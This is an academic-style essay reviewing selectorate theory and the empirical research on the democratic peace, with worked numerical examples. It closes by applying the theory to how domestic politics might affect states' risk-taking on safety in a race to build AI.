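Democracies may also win because they have more allies. In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss examined wars and militarized disputes from 1816 to 2000. They found that democracies fight alongside more allies, and that states with more allies are more likely to win. When they accounted for the number of allies, most of the apparent effect of democracy on victory disappeared, and in some versions of the analysis all of it did.

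Their explanation for the extra allies fits well with the distinction between public and private goods. Removing a common threat makes every ally safer, while a captured oil field has to be divided among them. Democracies may find it easier to bring in allies because their war aims are easier to share without reducing what each partner gets. Allies may also make a war seem more legitimate or give the government more confidence.

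This finding weakens the idea that democracies are inherently better at fighting. It does less damage to the selection argument, because a cautious leader can gather allies to raise her odds of winning to the level she requires. If she has a 60 percent chance of winning alone and needs 76 percent, she may look for partners first and stay out if she can't find them. An analysis that holds the number of allies constant would then remove part of the effect of her caution. But if democracies have more allies for unrelated reasons, such as geography or a shared enemy, their victories are little evidence of how carefully they choose wars.

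Governments often have little choice about fighting a rebellion on their own territory, so wars against insurgents offer a further comparison. Jason Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. When he matched democracies with similar autocracies, democracy had no significant effect on who won or how long the war lasted. Earlier work had suggested that democracies were especially likely to lose such wars, but much of it had looked only at democracies.

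Democracies show no advantage against insurgents, though they probably would if they were better at fighting in general. The lack of an advantage is easier to explain if democracies do well against other states by choosing suitable opponents, although insurgencies also demand different skills. Foreign campaigns against insurgents fit the selection argument less well. A government that sends troops abroad to fight a rebellion could usually have stayed out, so a cautious democratic leader should have avoided many of the campaigns that democracies went on to lose.

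## What happens when two democracies confront each other

A democratic leader who considers attacking another democracy faces an opponent with the same incentives. Each expects the other to put extra resources into a war, so neither can count on winning by trying harder. Both also need good odds before they will fight. In 1999, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues combined these two predictions to explain why democracies settle their disputes with each other but still go to war with autocracies.

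In the entry thresholds worked out earlier, a leader with a 60 percent chance of removal after defeat needed a 76 percent chance of winning, and a leader with a 10 percent chance of removal needed 43 percent. Suppose the first leads a democracy and the second an autocracy, and the democracy commits twice as large a share of its strength to any war. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength committed. The table shows how strong each attacker must be relative to its target before it will fight.

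| Attacker | Target | Attacker's strength as a multiple of the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | 3.2 |
| Democracy | Autocracy | 1.6 |
| Autocracy | Democracy | 1.5 |
| Autocracy | Autocracy | 0.75 |

The democracy's extra effort halves the advantage it needs against an autocracy, but doesn't help against another democracy that makes the same effort. The two middle rows are almost equal, but if democracies tried slightly harder, they would need less of an advantage to attack an autocracy than an autocracy would need to attack them. That would fit the claim that democracies start more wars against autocracies than autocracies start against democracies.

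Many pairs of democracies are more unequal than 3.2 to 1, so the attacker's caution cannot be the whole explanation. The target's leader also chooses whether to fight for whatever is in dispute or give it up. In the simple formula, she needs the same odds to fight as an attacker does. The two sides' chances of winning add up to 100 percent, so leaders who judge the odds correctly will both choose war only if the minimum odds they each require add up to no more than 100 percent.

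The thresholds of two democratic leaders add up to 152 percent, so one of them will always prefer to settle. Two autocrats' thresholds add up to 86 percent, so war between them is possible. For a democrat and an autocrat the total is 119 percent, and war requires either some overconfidence or an autocrat who is sure of surviving defeat, whose threshold would be only 20 percent.

### Colonial wars and weak democracies

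In selectorate theory, a democratic leader has no reason to spare a weak enemy, because a war she is almost certain to win easily puts her job at little risk. Colonial conquest therefore fits the theory. A strong democracy can also threaten a weak one, and the theory predicts that the weak one will give way, because its leader expects to lose a war and fears that defeat would remove her from office.

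In September 1898, Britain fought an autocracy and confronted another democracy within a few weeks. On 2 September, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener defeated the army of the Mahdist state at Omdurman in Sudan, killing more than 10,000 men and losing about 50. Later that month, at Fashoda, farther up the Nile, Kitchener met a small French expedition that had claimed the area for France. Both countries had elected governments, and Britain had a much stronger navy. The French government ordered its men to withdraw in November, and there was no war. The outcome fits selectorate theory, but British military power would explain it just as well.

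If weak democracies give way readily, we would expect strong ones to take advantage of them often. Yet powerful democracies leave many weaker ones alone, which the theory does not by itself explain. Alliances, satisfaction with existing borders, or a norm against coercing other democracies might explain it.

James Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) suggests another reason for restraint. A democracy that conquers territory and denies its inhabitants political rights is no longer a full democracy. Citizens who want to keep their form of government would have to let the people they conquered vote, which makes conquest less attractive. In Fearon's model, democracies willing to rule colonies are more prone to conflict than full democracies. Selectorate theory does not draw this distinction, because people in a colony have no say in choosing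 the leader and she loses no support by treating them badly.

### An offer the other side can refuse

Arena and Nicoletti accept, for the sake of argument, that democracies try harder in war, but they question whether peace between democracies follows. Their answer depends on how the model represents a settlement.

In the original theory, leaders choose between war and a settlement whose terms come from outside the game. Arena and Nicoletti first keep those terms fixed and let one side impose them, which leads to peace between democracies. Suppose the settlement gives each country half of a disputed territory, and the deciding leader's losses from war would equal 15 percent of the territory's value. If she has a 70 percent chance of winning everything, war is worth 55 percent to her, so she fights. If her opponent acquires a larger coalition and tries harder, her chance may fall to 60 percent.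 War is then worth 45 percent, so she settles. Only she chooses between war and settlement, so her opponent's greater effort can only make her less willing to fight.

Arena and Nicoletti then let one state propose terms, which the other can either accept or reject by going to war. War becomes less likely as the proposing state's winning coalition (W) grows, but more likely as the other state's does. Two democracies are therefore not necessarily more peaceful than any other pair of states.

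A simplified model, which is not their own, shows how this can happen. State A demands a share y of a territory from state B. A has a probability p of winning a war, which would cost it c. B's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C, and only B knows what it is. B refuses if it would do better by fighting, which is the case when its cost is below y − p. A's best demand is

y = p + (C − c)/2,

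and B refuses that demand with probability

(C − c) / (2C).

A's chance of winning, p, does not appear in the second formula. When p rises, A demands more, but B is willing to give up more, and the two changes cancel out. War effort therefore changes the terms of the settlement without making war less likely, unless it also changes the cost of war. It probably does, since a leader who plans to fight hard has to spend more. In the next table, a large coalition doubles a country's cost of war, from 0.1 to 0.2 for A and from an average of 0.1 to 0.2 for B.

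| Coalition of A, which makes the demand | Coalition of B, which can refuse | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 25% |
| Large | Small | 0% |
| Small | Large | 37.5% |
| Large | Large | 25% |

Two large-coalition leaders fight exactly as often as two small-coalition leaders. A large coalition in A leads A to demand less, because A would lose more if B refused. But a large coalition in B leads A to demand more, because A expects B to concede more to avoid fighting. Sometimes A misjudges and demands more than B will accept. This leads to war only because B can refuse. If A could impose its terms, it could demand everything without a war.

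A's uncertainty about B's cost matters as much as B's right to refuse. If A knew B's cost, it would demand the most that B would accept. In the third row of the table, B's cost lies between 0 and 0.4. If it lay between 0.1 and 0.3 instead, the average would be the same, but A would make a demand that B always accepted. A larger coalition could therefore make war more likely if it makes B's cost harder to guess, or less likely if it only raises that cost. Selectorate theory's core assumptions do not determine which effect a larger coalition has.

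Arena and Nicoletti argue only that the theory does not unambiguously predict the democratic peace, not that it predicts war between democracies. They recommend revising the theory, and their revision still emphasizes the size of the winning coalition.

### A repaired model and some alternatives

Schwarz (2022), in *Explaining patterns in the onset of interstate war*, attempted such a repair by simplifying the selectorate model, correcting it in response to Arena and Nicoletti and to Debs and Goemans, and joining it to Fearon's standard bargaining model. In Fearon's model, leaders who would both prefer a settlement to war fail to agree on one only for a specific reason, such as hidden information or a promise that one side cannot be trusted to keep.

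Schwarz argues that competition for office can cause a war without any of these problems, because it makes leaders willing to gamble in some situations and cautious in others. As an invented example, suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory, and each leader will lose office unless she brings home at least 60 percent of it. No division can keep both in office. An equal split would remove them both, while a war gives each an even chance of winning the whole territory. If they value office enough, both will fight, even though they agree about the odds and know that war is wasteful. If their supporters would accept 40 percent, an equal split would keep both leaders in office, and neither would have a reason to gamble.

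The repaired model aims to explain six findings from later research:

1. Democracies and autocracies each tend to keep peace among themselves.
2. Economic development generally reduces conflict.
3. Peace between democracies depends especially on economic development.
4. Democracies are not generally more peaceful when all their opponents are counted.
5. Democratic leaders are more sensitive than autocrats to domestic pressures that make a foreign conflict attractive.
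6. Leaders with problems at home tend to target more powerful states.

The last finding is the opposite of choosing an easy target. It resembles gambling for resurrection.

Schwarz's model keeps the link between domestic politics and war, but whether two democracies stay at peace also depends on their resources, their relative power, the costs of war and sudden changes in what people want. Like the 1999 article, the model has the weakness of explaining patterns that researchers already knew.

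Several other models also produce peace between democracies, but for different reasons. In Debs and Goemans's model, the reason is that democratic leaders are free to make concessions. In *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, by Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, war can start because each side fears that the other will attack. A leader in a full or limited democracy may lose power if he fails to stand up to a foreign threat, but only a leader in a full democracy also loses the median voter's support if he attacks a country that isn't hostile. Two full democracies therefore have less reason to fear each other, even if neither is a formidable opponent. A limited democracy is more dangerous than a full one because it punishes its leader for weakness but not for aggression.

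Krainin and Ramsay (2018) argue in *Dyadic Conflict* that regimes can behave differently in similar circumstances only if they value the possible settlements differently. For example, a disputed territory might contain a mountain pass that protects a whole population and a mine whose profits a few people can keep. Leaders who answer to citizens and leaders who answer to elites will value the pass and the mine differently, so the risk of war depends on which two regimes are bargaining.

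### Simulated leaders and human volunteers

Mathematical models usually assume that leaders choose the best available strategy. Bausch instead built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers interact. Peace emerged between democracies in the simulation because their leaders were more accountable at home, even though he did not program democracies to treat each other differently.

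Peace Science Digest's *Democracies, Domestic Politics, and War*, which covers the war-game study described earlier, reports that war followed 70 percent of disputes between two autocracies, nearly a third of those between a democracy and an autocracy, and only 2.5 percent of those between two democracies. The next table shows how often each leader chose diplomacy.

| Leader | Against a democracy | Against an autocracy |
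|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 99% | 98% |
| Autocratic | 74% | About 50% |

The simulated democrats were almost as reluctant to fight autocracies as to fight each other. In mixed pairs, autocrats chose war about 13 times as often as democrats did. The simulation reproduced the peace between democracies, but not the claimed tendency of democracies to start more wars against autocracies than autocracies start against them. This is probably because both sides in every dispute had equal resources, so a democratic leader never faced the weak opponents that the theory expects her to attack.

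Democratic leaders invested nearly twice as much in their wars as autocrats did and won almost two-thirds of their wars against autocrats. They also invested more than the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no leader could do better by changing only her own choice. Overinvesting helps a democracy win but makes its wars wasteful, and a war between two democracies that both overinvest would consume an especially large amount of resources.

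Bausch and Schwarz both derive peace between democracies from selectorate theory, but their models cannot both be right about autocracies. Bausch found no peace among autocracies, whereas Schwarz treats such a peace as an established pattern that a good theory should explain.

Adding democracies to the simulated world made no difference to the total amount of conflict until they were about 60 percent of all states, after which conflict declined. This is surprising because, if states met at random and the rate of war for each type of pair stayed the same, the share of disputes ending in war would fall steadily, from 70 percent with no democracies to about 28 percent when they made up 60 percent of states. Something must have offset the fall. The spread of democracy may have changed how leaders behaved, or which states they came into conflict with.

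Human volunteers fit the theory less well. In a laboratory experiment, Bausch (2017), in *Democracy and War Effort*, varied the rules by which groups chose their leaders. Leaders of democratic groups were more likely than leaders of autocratic groups to choose conflict over a negotiated settlement, the reverse of what he had expected. Once in a conflict, they did not mobilize more resources overall, but they were less willing to settle and made more effort in the last round. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim about effort, that democratic leaders find it hard to stop short of victory, but not the claim that they are choosier about entering conflicts. Volunteers in a laboratory have much less to lose than a head of government, so their readiness to fight may not carry over to real wars.

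Voters may also avoid war with a democracy for reasons other than those in the theory. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, who embedded experiments in opinion polls in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that people were substantially less willing to support military strikes against a democracy than against an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because they saw the democracy as less threatening and thought it less moral to attack, not because they expected higher costs or failure. Leaders might still worry about a hard fight when their voters do not, but the moral objection is closer to the explanation based on norms.

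### Do targets believe a democracy's threats?

Because so many theories predict peace between democracies, Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, looked for an outcome on which the theories disagree. He compared the view that democratic institutions constrain leaders by making war politically damaging with the view that they reveal information about whether a government is willing to fight.

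An opposition party has reason to speak out if a war would be unpopular, which makes it difficult for the government to bluff. If the opposition supports the government's threat, a foreign opponent has good reason to believe it. During the Fashoda crisis, for example, the former Liberal prime minister Lord Rosebery publicly backed the Conservative government's position. A democratic leader may also face audience costs, the political penalties for making a threat and then backing down.

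Schultz modelled a dispute over a good worth 1, which belongs to the target. The challenger may threaten force, and the target may concede or resist. If the target resists, the challenger must either fight or back down and incur an audience cost a. A challenger that expects war to be worth w will carry out its threat if w is greater than −a.

If democracy mainly makes war more costly, it lowers w, so more of a democracy's threats are bluffs and targets should resist them more often. If democracy mainly raises audience costs, more of its threats are genuine and targets should resist less. In the part of the model where some leaders bluff and others don't dare to, the target resists with probability

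1 / (1 + a).

At this rate, a leader on the borderline gains nothing on average by bluffing. Raising the audience cost from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces resistance from 80 to 67 percent. The overall frequency of war cannot show which of the two views is correct, because both allow it to rise or fall as a state becomes more democratic.

Schultz tested the predictions on 1,654 militarized disputes between 1816 and 1980. He counted a target as resisting if it answered with its own threat, display or use of force. Targets resisted democratic challengers less often, as the information view predicts. For instance, in a dispute over policy between two neighbouring minor powers, the estimated chance of resistance was 43 percent if the challenger was not a democracy and 34 percent if it was. Being a democracy reduced a challenger's chance of meeting resistance about as much as being a major power did.

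The result was statistically significant only when Schultz left out disputes during the two world wars. Targets resisted in 41 percent of those disputes and 62 percent of the rest. Treating the wartime disputes separately is reasonable, since a country already in a world war has less freedom to respond to a new challenge. But controlling for whether each state was already at war did not explain the difference, so it is unknown why the effect weakens in these periods.

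Schultz also considered whether democracies pick targets that are likely to back down, as selectorate theory suggests. He repeated the analysis with fixed effects for the target countries, to control for any lasting tendency to yield. In the original analysis, a target's odds of resisting were about 33 percent lower against a democracy. With these controls they were about 24 percent lower, and the change was not statistically significant. Democracies could still have chosen moments when a target was unusually weak, which these controls would not account for.

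Schultz also found no significant difference in how often democratic and autocratic targets resisted, whether or not the challenger was a democracy. This is some evidence against the claim that weak democracies give way, since democratic targets should resist less often if their leaders have more to fear from defeat. However, his measure of resistance includes minor shows of force, so a government could count as resisting and still back down before war.

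Schultz's main result is less of a problem for selectorate theory. His version of the constraint view assumes that war hurts democratic leaders more than other leaders, but it leaves out the extra effort that selectorate theory expects them to make once war begins. A target that expects a democracy to mobilize heavily has good reason to concede, even if it has learned nothing from the democracy's newspapers or opposition parties.

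## Is coalition size the cause, or something else about democracy?

Researchers can't count the members of a winning coalition (W) in every country and year, so the selectorate theorists estimated its size from existing data on regime types. Other researchers use much of the same data to measure democracy. A statistical link between W and behaviour in war could therefore come from the number of supporters a leader needs, or from something else democracies share, such as an opposition that can criticize the government.

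### How the index scores a country

The index in *The Logic of Political Survival* gives a country one point for each of four features and divides the total by four. Three features come from the Polity data, and the fourth, whether the government is civilian, comes from data collected by Arthur Banks. The table applies the rules to present-day Germany and the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev.

| Feature | Germany | Soviet Union |
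|---|---|---|
| The government is civilian | 1 | 1 |
| The leader does not take office by heredity or an unopposed election | 1 | 0 |
| The leader's office is open to people outside a hereditary line | 1 | 1 |
| Stable political groups compete for national influence | 1 | 0 |
| W (total divided by four) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The Soviet Union gets the third point because Polity counts selection by a party elite as open. Its score of 0.5 fits badly with the theory, which treats one-party states as a standard example of a tiny coalition.

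The measure of the selectorate (S) is cruder still, with three values that depend on whether a country has a legislature and whether it is elected. The Soviet Union had an elected legislature, so its S is 1 and its W/S is 0.5, while the one-party state in the first table of regimes had a W/S of 1/40,000. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a correlation of 0.99 between the measures of W and W/S. Tests that use these measures can't separate the effect of a large coalition from the effect of weak loyalty.

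The index also gives every full democracy the same score. In the theory, coalition size depends on the electoral rules, but *Building Blocks of Politics* points out that the early tests did not distinguish between electoral systems.

W correlates at about 0.8 with standard measures of democracy, which leaves about a third of its variation unexplained. That is enough for a statistical test. But full democracies all score 1, so much of the remaining variation is among autocracies and reflects differences such as whether a general or a civilian is in charge. Those differences may have little to do with how many supporters the leader needs.

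### A control that did not control

The theorists knew that W might just be standing in for democracy, so they tried to control for democracy in their analyses. Clarke and Stone showed that their method failed to do this. Suppose that an outcome y, such as government spending, depends on both W and democracy D:

y = a + bW + cD.

The theorists first predicted each country's democracy score from its W, leaving a residual u, the part of the score that W did not predict:

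D = g + hW + u.

They then used u in place of D. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what this does:

y = (a + cg) + (b + ch)W + cu.

The coefficient on W is now b + ch instead of b, so it combines W's own effect with the effect of the democracy that tends to accompany a large coalition. The theorists would have got the same coefficient by leaving democracy out.

They corrected for income in the same way, and this sometimes changed the result more than correcting for democracy did. In their analysis of national savings, the uncorrected coefficient on W was 12.64. Democracy had lowered it by 7.82 and income had raised it by 23.04, so the corrected coefficient was −2.58. A large coalition had seemed to raise savings mainly because countries with large coalitions are richer.

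Clarke and Stone reran 70 results from the book's chapters on economic growth and public goods. In 28 of them W or W/S lost statistical significance, and in five it had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, in a longer 2006 draft of their paper, *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, the gain in life expectancy from having the largest coalition instead of the smallest fell from about 13.5 years to 2.7.

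The book also found that large-coalition states were less likely to be at war. In all three versions of the draft's corrected analysis, a larger W or W/S went with more war, though the result was significant in only one. This is only limited evidence against the two predictions about war. A leader who picks only winnable wars may still fight many of them, as Britain did in its colonies. Clarke and Stone also did not rerun the tests of war effort or of how leaders respond to the odds of victory.

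They also tried measuring W/S as the share of the electorate that had voted for the parties in government. This measure covers twenty democracies and gave the theory almost no support, with two results in its favour, ten against and 17 inconclusive. But it counts the votes the governing parties received, whereas W is the number they needed. A government that wins by a landslide therefore scores higher even though it didn't need any more supporters.

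### What the reply defended

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their controls and ran new tests without residuals, controlling instead for the elements of democracy that are not part of W (coalition size). Coalition size had a significant effect, as predicted, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. It also explained more of the variation in 25 of them than the other elements of democracy did.

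The two sides reached such different results partly because they controlled for different things. Clarke and Stone used an overall democracy score that already contains three of W's four components, so their control may have removed some of the effect of coalition size. The reply avoids this problem, but it attributes to W all the effects of its components. Two of those components measure political competition. If competition makes governments provide more public goods for a reason unrelated to coalition size, W will still appear to be the cause.

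The reply therefore restores the evidence that the features in the index matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because they enlarge the coalition. Its tests also concern what governments provide, which is only indirect evidence about how leaders choose and fight wars. Arena and Nicoletti separately object that the theory's assumptions don't imply its conclusions, and this objection would stand even if every test had succeeded.

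### A newer measure

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old index with one based on data from V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks thousands of country experts to rate features of political systems. They compared the new W with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The new W generally predicted these measures better, both across all regimes and within democracies and autocracies separately. The result within democracies addresses one complaint about the old index, that it could not distinguish one full democracy from another.

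These tests do not cover war. The 2004 findings on war effort and choosing fights are based on the old index, so it is uncertain whether they would hold with the new one. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's 2025 study of disputes did not settle this, because its main test used a cut-off on the Polity scale.

Both versions of W estimate the size of the coalition from a country's institutions. A V-Dem policy brief describes data that Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues collected on the social groups that support each regime, including the size of each group. These data come closer to counting supporters, though a leader may not need every group that supports her.

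Leaders can change the size of their coalitions, and a better measure would not solve that problem. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that a leader who fears a popular revolt will enlarge her coalition to win back support, while one who fears a coup will purge it. They found that the estimated risk of a revolt or coup predicted institutional change at least as well as actual revolts and coups did. The same fears could affect decisions about war. If a dictator who fears a coup purges his officers and starts a war to strengthen his position, the records will show a small coalition followed by a war, even though the fear of a coup caused both.

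### The case for political competition

The main rival explanation is that leaders behave differently when an organized opposition could replace them. In *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017) argue that such a leader avoids foreign policies that her opponents could attack as wrong, unnecessary or too costly. A conflict with another democracy is hard to defend on all three counts, because voters regard the other government as legitimate, a negotiated settlement was probably available, and the enemy will be difficult to beat.

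The last of these reasons comes from selectorate theory, so the two explanations are partly compatible. Goldsmith and colleagues go further and argue that a large coalition has little effect without competition. If nobody can point out a leader's mistakes, her supporters may never learn that she could have served them better. Competition can also restrain a leader with few supporters if rivals within the ruling group can challenge him.

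They tested this by splitting democracy into competition, constraints on the executive, and participation. Each part combines two items from Polity. The next table shows how these overlap with the old index of W.

| Item | Part of W? | Category in the 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of choosing the leader | Yes | Competition |
| Competitiveness of political participation | Yes | Competition |
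| Openness of the leader's office | Yes | Participation |
| Rules on who may participate | No | Participation |
| Limits on the leader's decisions | No | Constraint |
| Rules for transferring power | No | Constraint |
| Civilian government | Yes | None |

The study covers 1951 to 2006 and includes every pair of states twice for each year, once with each state as the possible initiator of an international crisis. States with more competition were less likely to start a crisis with a democracy. Between neighbours already at high risk of conflict, moving from low to high competition lowered the chance of starting a crisis in a given year by about three percentage points. The average for all neighbours was 1.1 percent. Constraints and participation had no comparable effect.

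Goldsmith and colleagues then replaced participation with W, the measure of coalition size. Competition still reduced the chance of starting a crisis with a democracy, but coalition size did not, even among states of similar power, where the theory predicts that a large-coalition leader will be especially wary.

This is the most direct test of the two explanations, but it somewhat favored competition. W includes both of the items that make up the competition measure, but records only whether a country passes a set level on each. When two overlapping measures are in the same analysis, the more precise one is likely to appear more important. The result shows that the old index of W adds little once competition is accounted for. The newer measure of W might do better.

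Peru's relations with Ecuador illustrate the argument. Since their war in 1941, Peru has started three crises with Ecuador while Ecuador was democratic, all when political competition in Peru was below the level classed as high in the study. Strong constraints on Peru's executive did not prevent two of them, in 1981 and 1991. But a single pair of countries with a long-running border dispute can't show that more competition would have prevented the crises.

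Competition is a less convincing explanation of war effort. Goldsmith's 2007 study linked competition to greater effort, but Orsun found a lower wartime burden in regimes that tolerated more opposition. Competition may therefore affect whether states start conflicts without explaining how hard they fight once they are in them.

### Courts, legislatures and civil society

Other researchers have found that constraints do matter. *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018) uses V-Dem data on 173 countries from 1900 to 2010 to compare three ways of holding a leader to account. Voters can remove her at an election, legislatures and courts can block or investigate her, and organized groups can protest or withdraw their support between elections. All three helped explain why democracies do not fight each other, but the evidence was weakest for elections when the researchers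 tested all three together.

This fits poorly with selectorate theory, in which a democratic leader is cautious because she could lose the next election. It is less of a problem if protests and hearings work by warning her that she is losing supporters. Hegre and colleagues count civil society groups' ability to help a leader's opponents at elections as part of those groups' power.

The disagreement with Goldsmith and colleagues over constraints may come from how each study defines them. In the 2017 study, half of the constraint score depends on whether a country has settled rules for transferring power, and hereditary succession counts as a settled rule. An absolute monarch can therefore score points for a rule that does nothing to stop him from going to war. The V-Dem measures are closer to what most people mean by a check on the executive. Both studies still give more weight to people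 who can challenge a leader while she governs than to the number of people who vote for her.

### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Autocracies offer another test of whether coalition size is the cause. Nearly all autocrats need few supporters, so if size were what mattered, they should behave fairly similarly. Jessica Weeks argued in 2012 that they do not. As in her later work with Croco on war outcomes, she separated autocrats whom insiders can remove from those whom insiders can't, such as rulers who have taken personal control of appointments and the security services.

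The Soviet Union had leaders of both kinds. Joseph Stalin had many of his senior colleagues killed, and nobody removed him. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues dismissed him in October 1964, two years after he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. Their complaints included reckless foreign policy. The rules of the old index give the country a W of 0.5 under both men.

Weeks also distinguished civilian insiders from military ones, because officers tend to see force as more useful and more necessary. She found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more likely than democracies to start conflicts, while military juntas and regimes controlled by one man were more likely to. Her earlier research, which Hegre and colleagues cite, had found that single-party regimes can send credible signals in a crisis, an ability that other scholars had attributed to democracies.

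The difference between juntas and party regimes is especially hard for selectorate theory to explain. As the earlier budget example showed, a junta leader has less money to spare than a leader who draws the same number of supporters from a large selectorate. He would find it harder to make up for a defeat, so he should be more careful about starting wars. Weeks found the opposite. A defender of the theory could reply that war is more attractive to officers because victory brings them promotions and bigger budgets. But then what supporters want matters as well as how many of them there are.

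A dictator with a larger coalition may even be less constrained. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain*, a study of elite influence in non-democracies, argues, against selectorate theory, that insiders can counterbalance a dictator only if he shares power with a few of them, because larger groups have conflicting interests and find it harder to act together. For example, a thousand officials would find it harder than ten senior officers to organize their leader's removal without being discovered.

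Comparing democracies with the average autocracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose that democracies and civilian party regimes each start one dispute per decade, and personal dictatorships start three. If the two kinds of autocracy are equally common, the average autocracy starts two disputes per decade, twice as many as a democracy, although no individual autocracy starts two. A party regime can also become a personal dictatorship while its formal institutions stay the same, if its leader removes the colleagues who could have dismissed him.

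## What the theory predicts about a race to build AI

No published work seems to apply selectorate theory to a race to build AI, so any prediction about one is an inference from a theory of war. Leaders in an AI race still want to stay in office and need a winning coalition (W) to do it. But the theory also assumes that a leader can stay out of a contest without losing anything, pays for it with money her supporters would otherwise get, and finds out in the end whether she has won. These assumptions are doubtful for an AI race. The numbers below illustrate what happens when they change and are not estimates of how any real government would behave.

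### Race models without voters

The existing models of AI races leave out domestic politics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

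A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e multiplied by the safety level. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The gain and the risk balance when

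safety level = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table uses the model's formulas for two teams, with μ set to 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table. The race is safest when teams don't know their own strength or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

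Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), model states instead of teams. They find that a trailing state will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile to the leading state or is not very capable. If the two are highly hostile and the gap is small, the weaker state cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. This resembles gambling for resurrection, except that the state gambles because it is behind in the race, whether or not its leader is in political trouble.

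Domestic politics could change how much a leader minds losing. Suppose she values office at F, keeps it if her country wins, loses it in a disaster, and has a chance d of losing it if the rival succeeds. Winning is then worth 1 + F to her, and the rival's success is worth 1 − e + (1 − d)F. Dividing both by 1 + F returns them to the model's scale, on which her personal enmity is

(e + dF) / (1 + F).

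This is an average of e and d, weighted more heavily toward d the more she values office. If e is 0.5 and F is 4, the average is 0.58 for a leader with a 60 percent chance of removal and 0.18 for a leader with a 10 percent chance. With μ at 0.25 and no information about capabilities, a race between two leaders who each have a 60 percent chance of removal ends in disaster 78 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two leaders who each have a 10 percent chance.

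A large-coalition leader would therefore take more risks with safety if losing the race were more likely to remove her from office. It is uncertain whether defeat endangers democratic leaders more than dictators, even in wars, where there are records to check.

### When staying out has a price

The original entry threshold was based on the assumption that a leader who declines to fight keeps her job. That assumption is often reasonable for a war she could start, because there is no war if she doesn't start it. But a rival can win a race whether or not she takes part. Voters who see another country with the most powerful AI might blame a leader who never competed almost as much as one who competed and lost.

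Let s be the share of the political cost of defeat that a leader also bears if she stays out. If her supporters remove her with probability d after a defeat, they remove her with probability sd after she stays out. (In the discussion of Vietnam, s was the whole chance of removal, not a share of d.) With B as the value of the prize and c as the cost of taking part, she enters when her chance of winning, p, satisfies

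p > ((1 − s)dF + c) / (B + dF).

The next table uses the same values as for war, B = 1, F = 4 and c = 0.2. The chance of removal after defeat is 60 percent for the large-coalition leader and 10 percent for the small-coalition leader.

| Share of the cost borne by staying out (s) | Large-coalition leader's threshold | Small-coalition leader's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
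| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A large-coalition leader is much choosier than a small-coalition leader about entering a race when staying out does her no harm. But if staying out is as bad for her as losing, she becomes the less choosy one, because only a victory can protect her job and she has more to fear from losing it. She will then enter with a 6 percent chance of winning.

The two thresholds are equal when s = 1 − c/B, whatever the values of d and F. If a leader's chance of winning, p, is exactly c/B, the expected prize equals the cost of taking part, so her choice depends only on the risk of losing office. She is removed with probability (1 − p)d if she enters and sd if she stays out. These probabilities are equal when s = 1 − p, which in this case is 1 − c/B.

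Selectorate theory doesn't give a value for s, which depends on whom supporters blame. Croco's finding that audiences punish leaders who were responsible for a lost war doesn't settle the value, since someone is also responsible for a decision to stay out. Voters might excuse a leader who stayed out because the race was dangerous. Or they might forgive a leader who tried and failed more readily than one who never tried, which would put s above 1.

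The value of s could also differ between regimes. A dictator who controls the press may be able to hide the fact that his country is behind, while an elected leader's opponents will point it out. If s is 1 for the elected leader and 0 for the dictator, their thresholds are 0.06 and 0.43. If voters pay no attention to AI but a dictator's generals do, the values of s could be reversed, and the thresholds would be 0.76 for the elected leader and 0.14 for the dictator. These gaps are as large as any from the difference in d, so the size of a leader's coalition is not enough to predict whether she will race.

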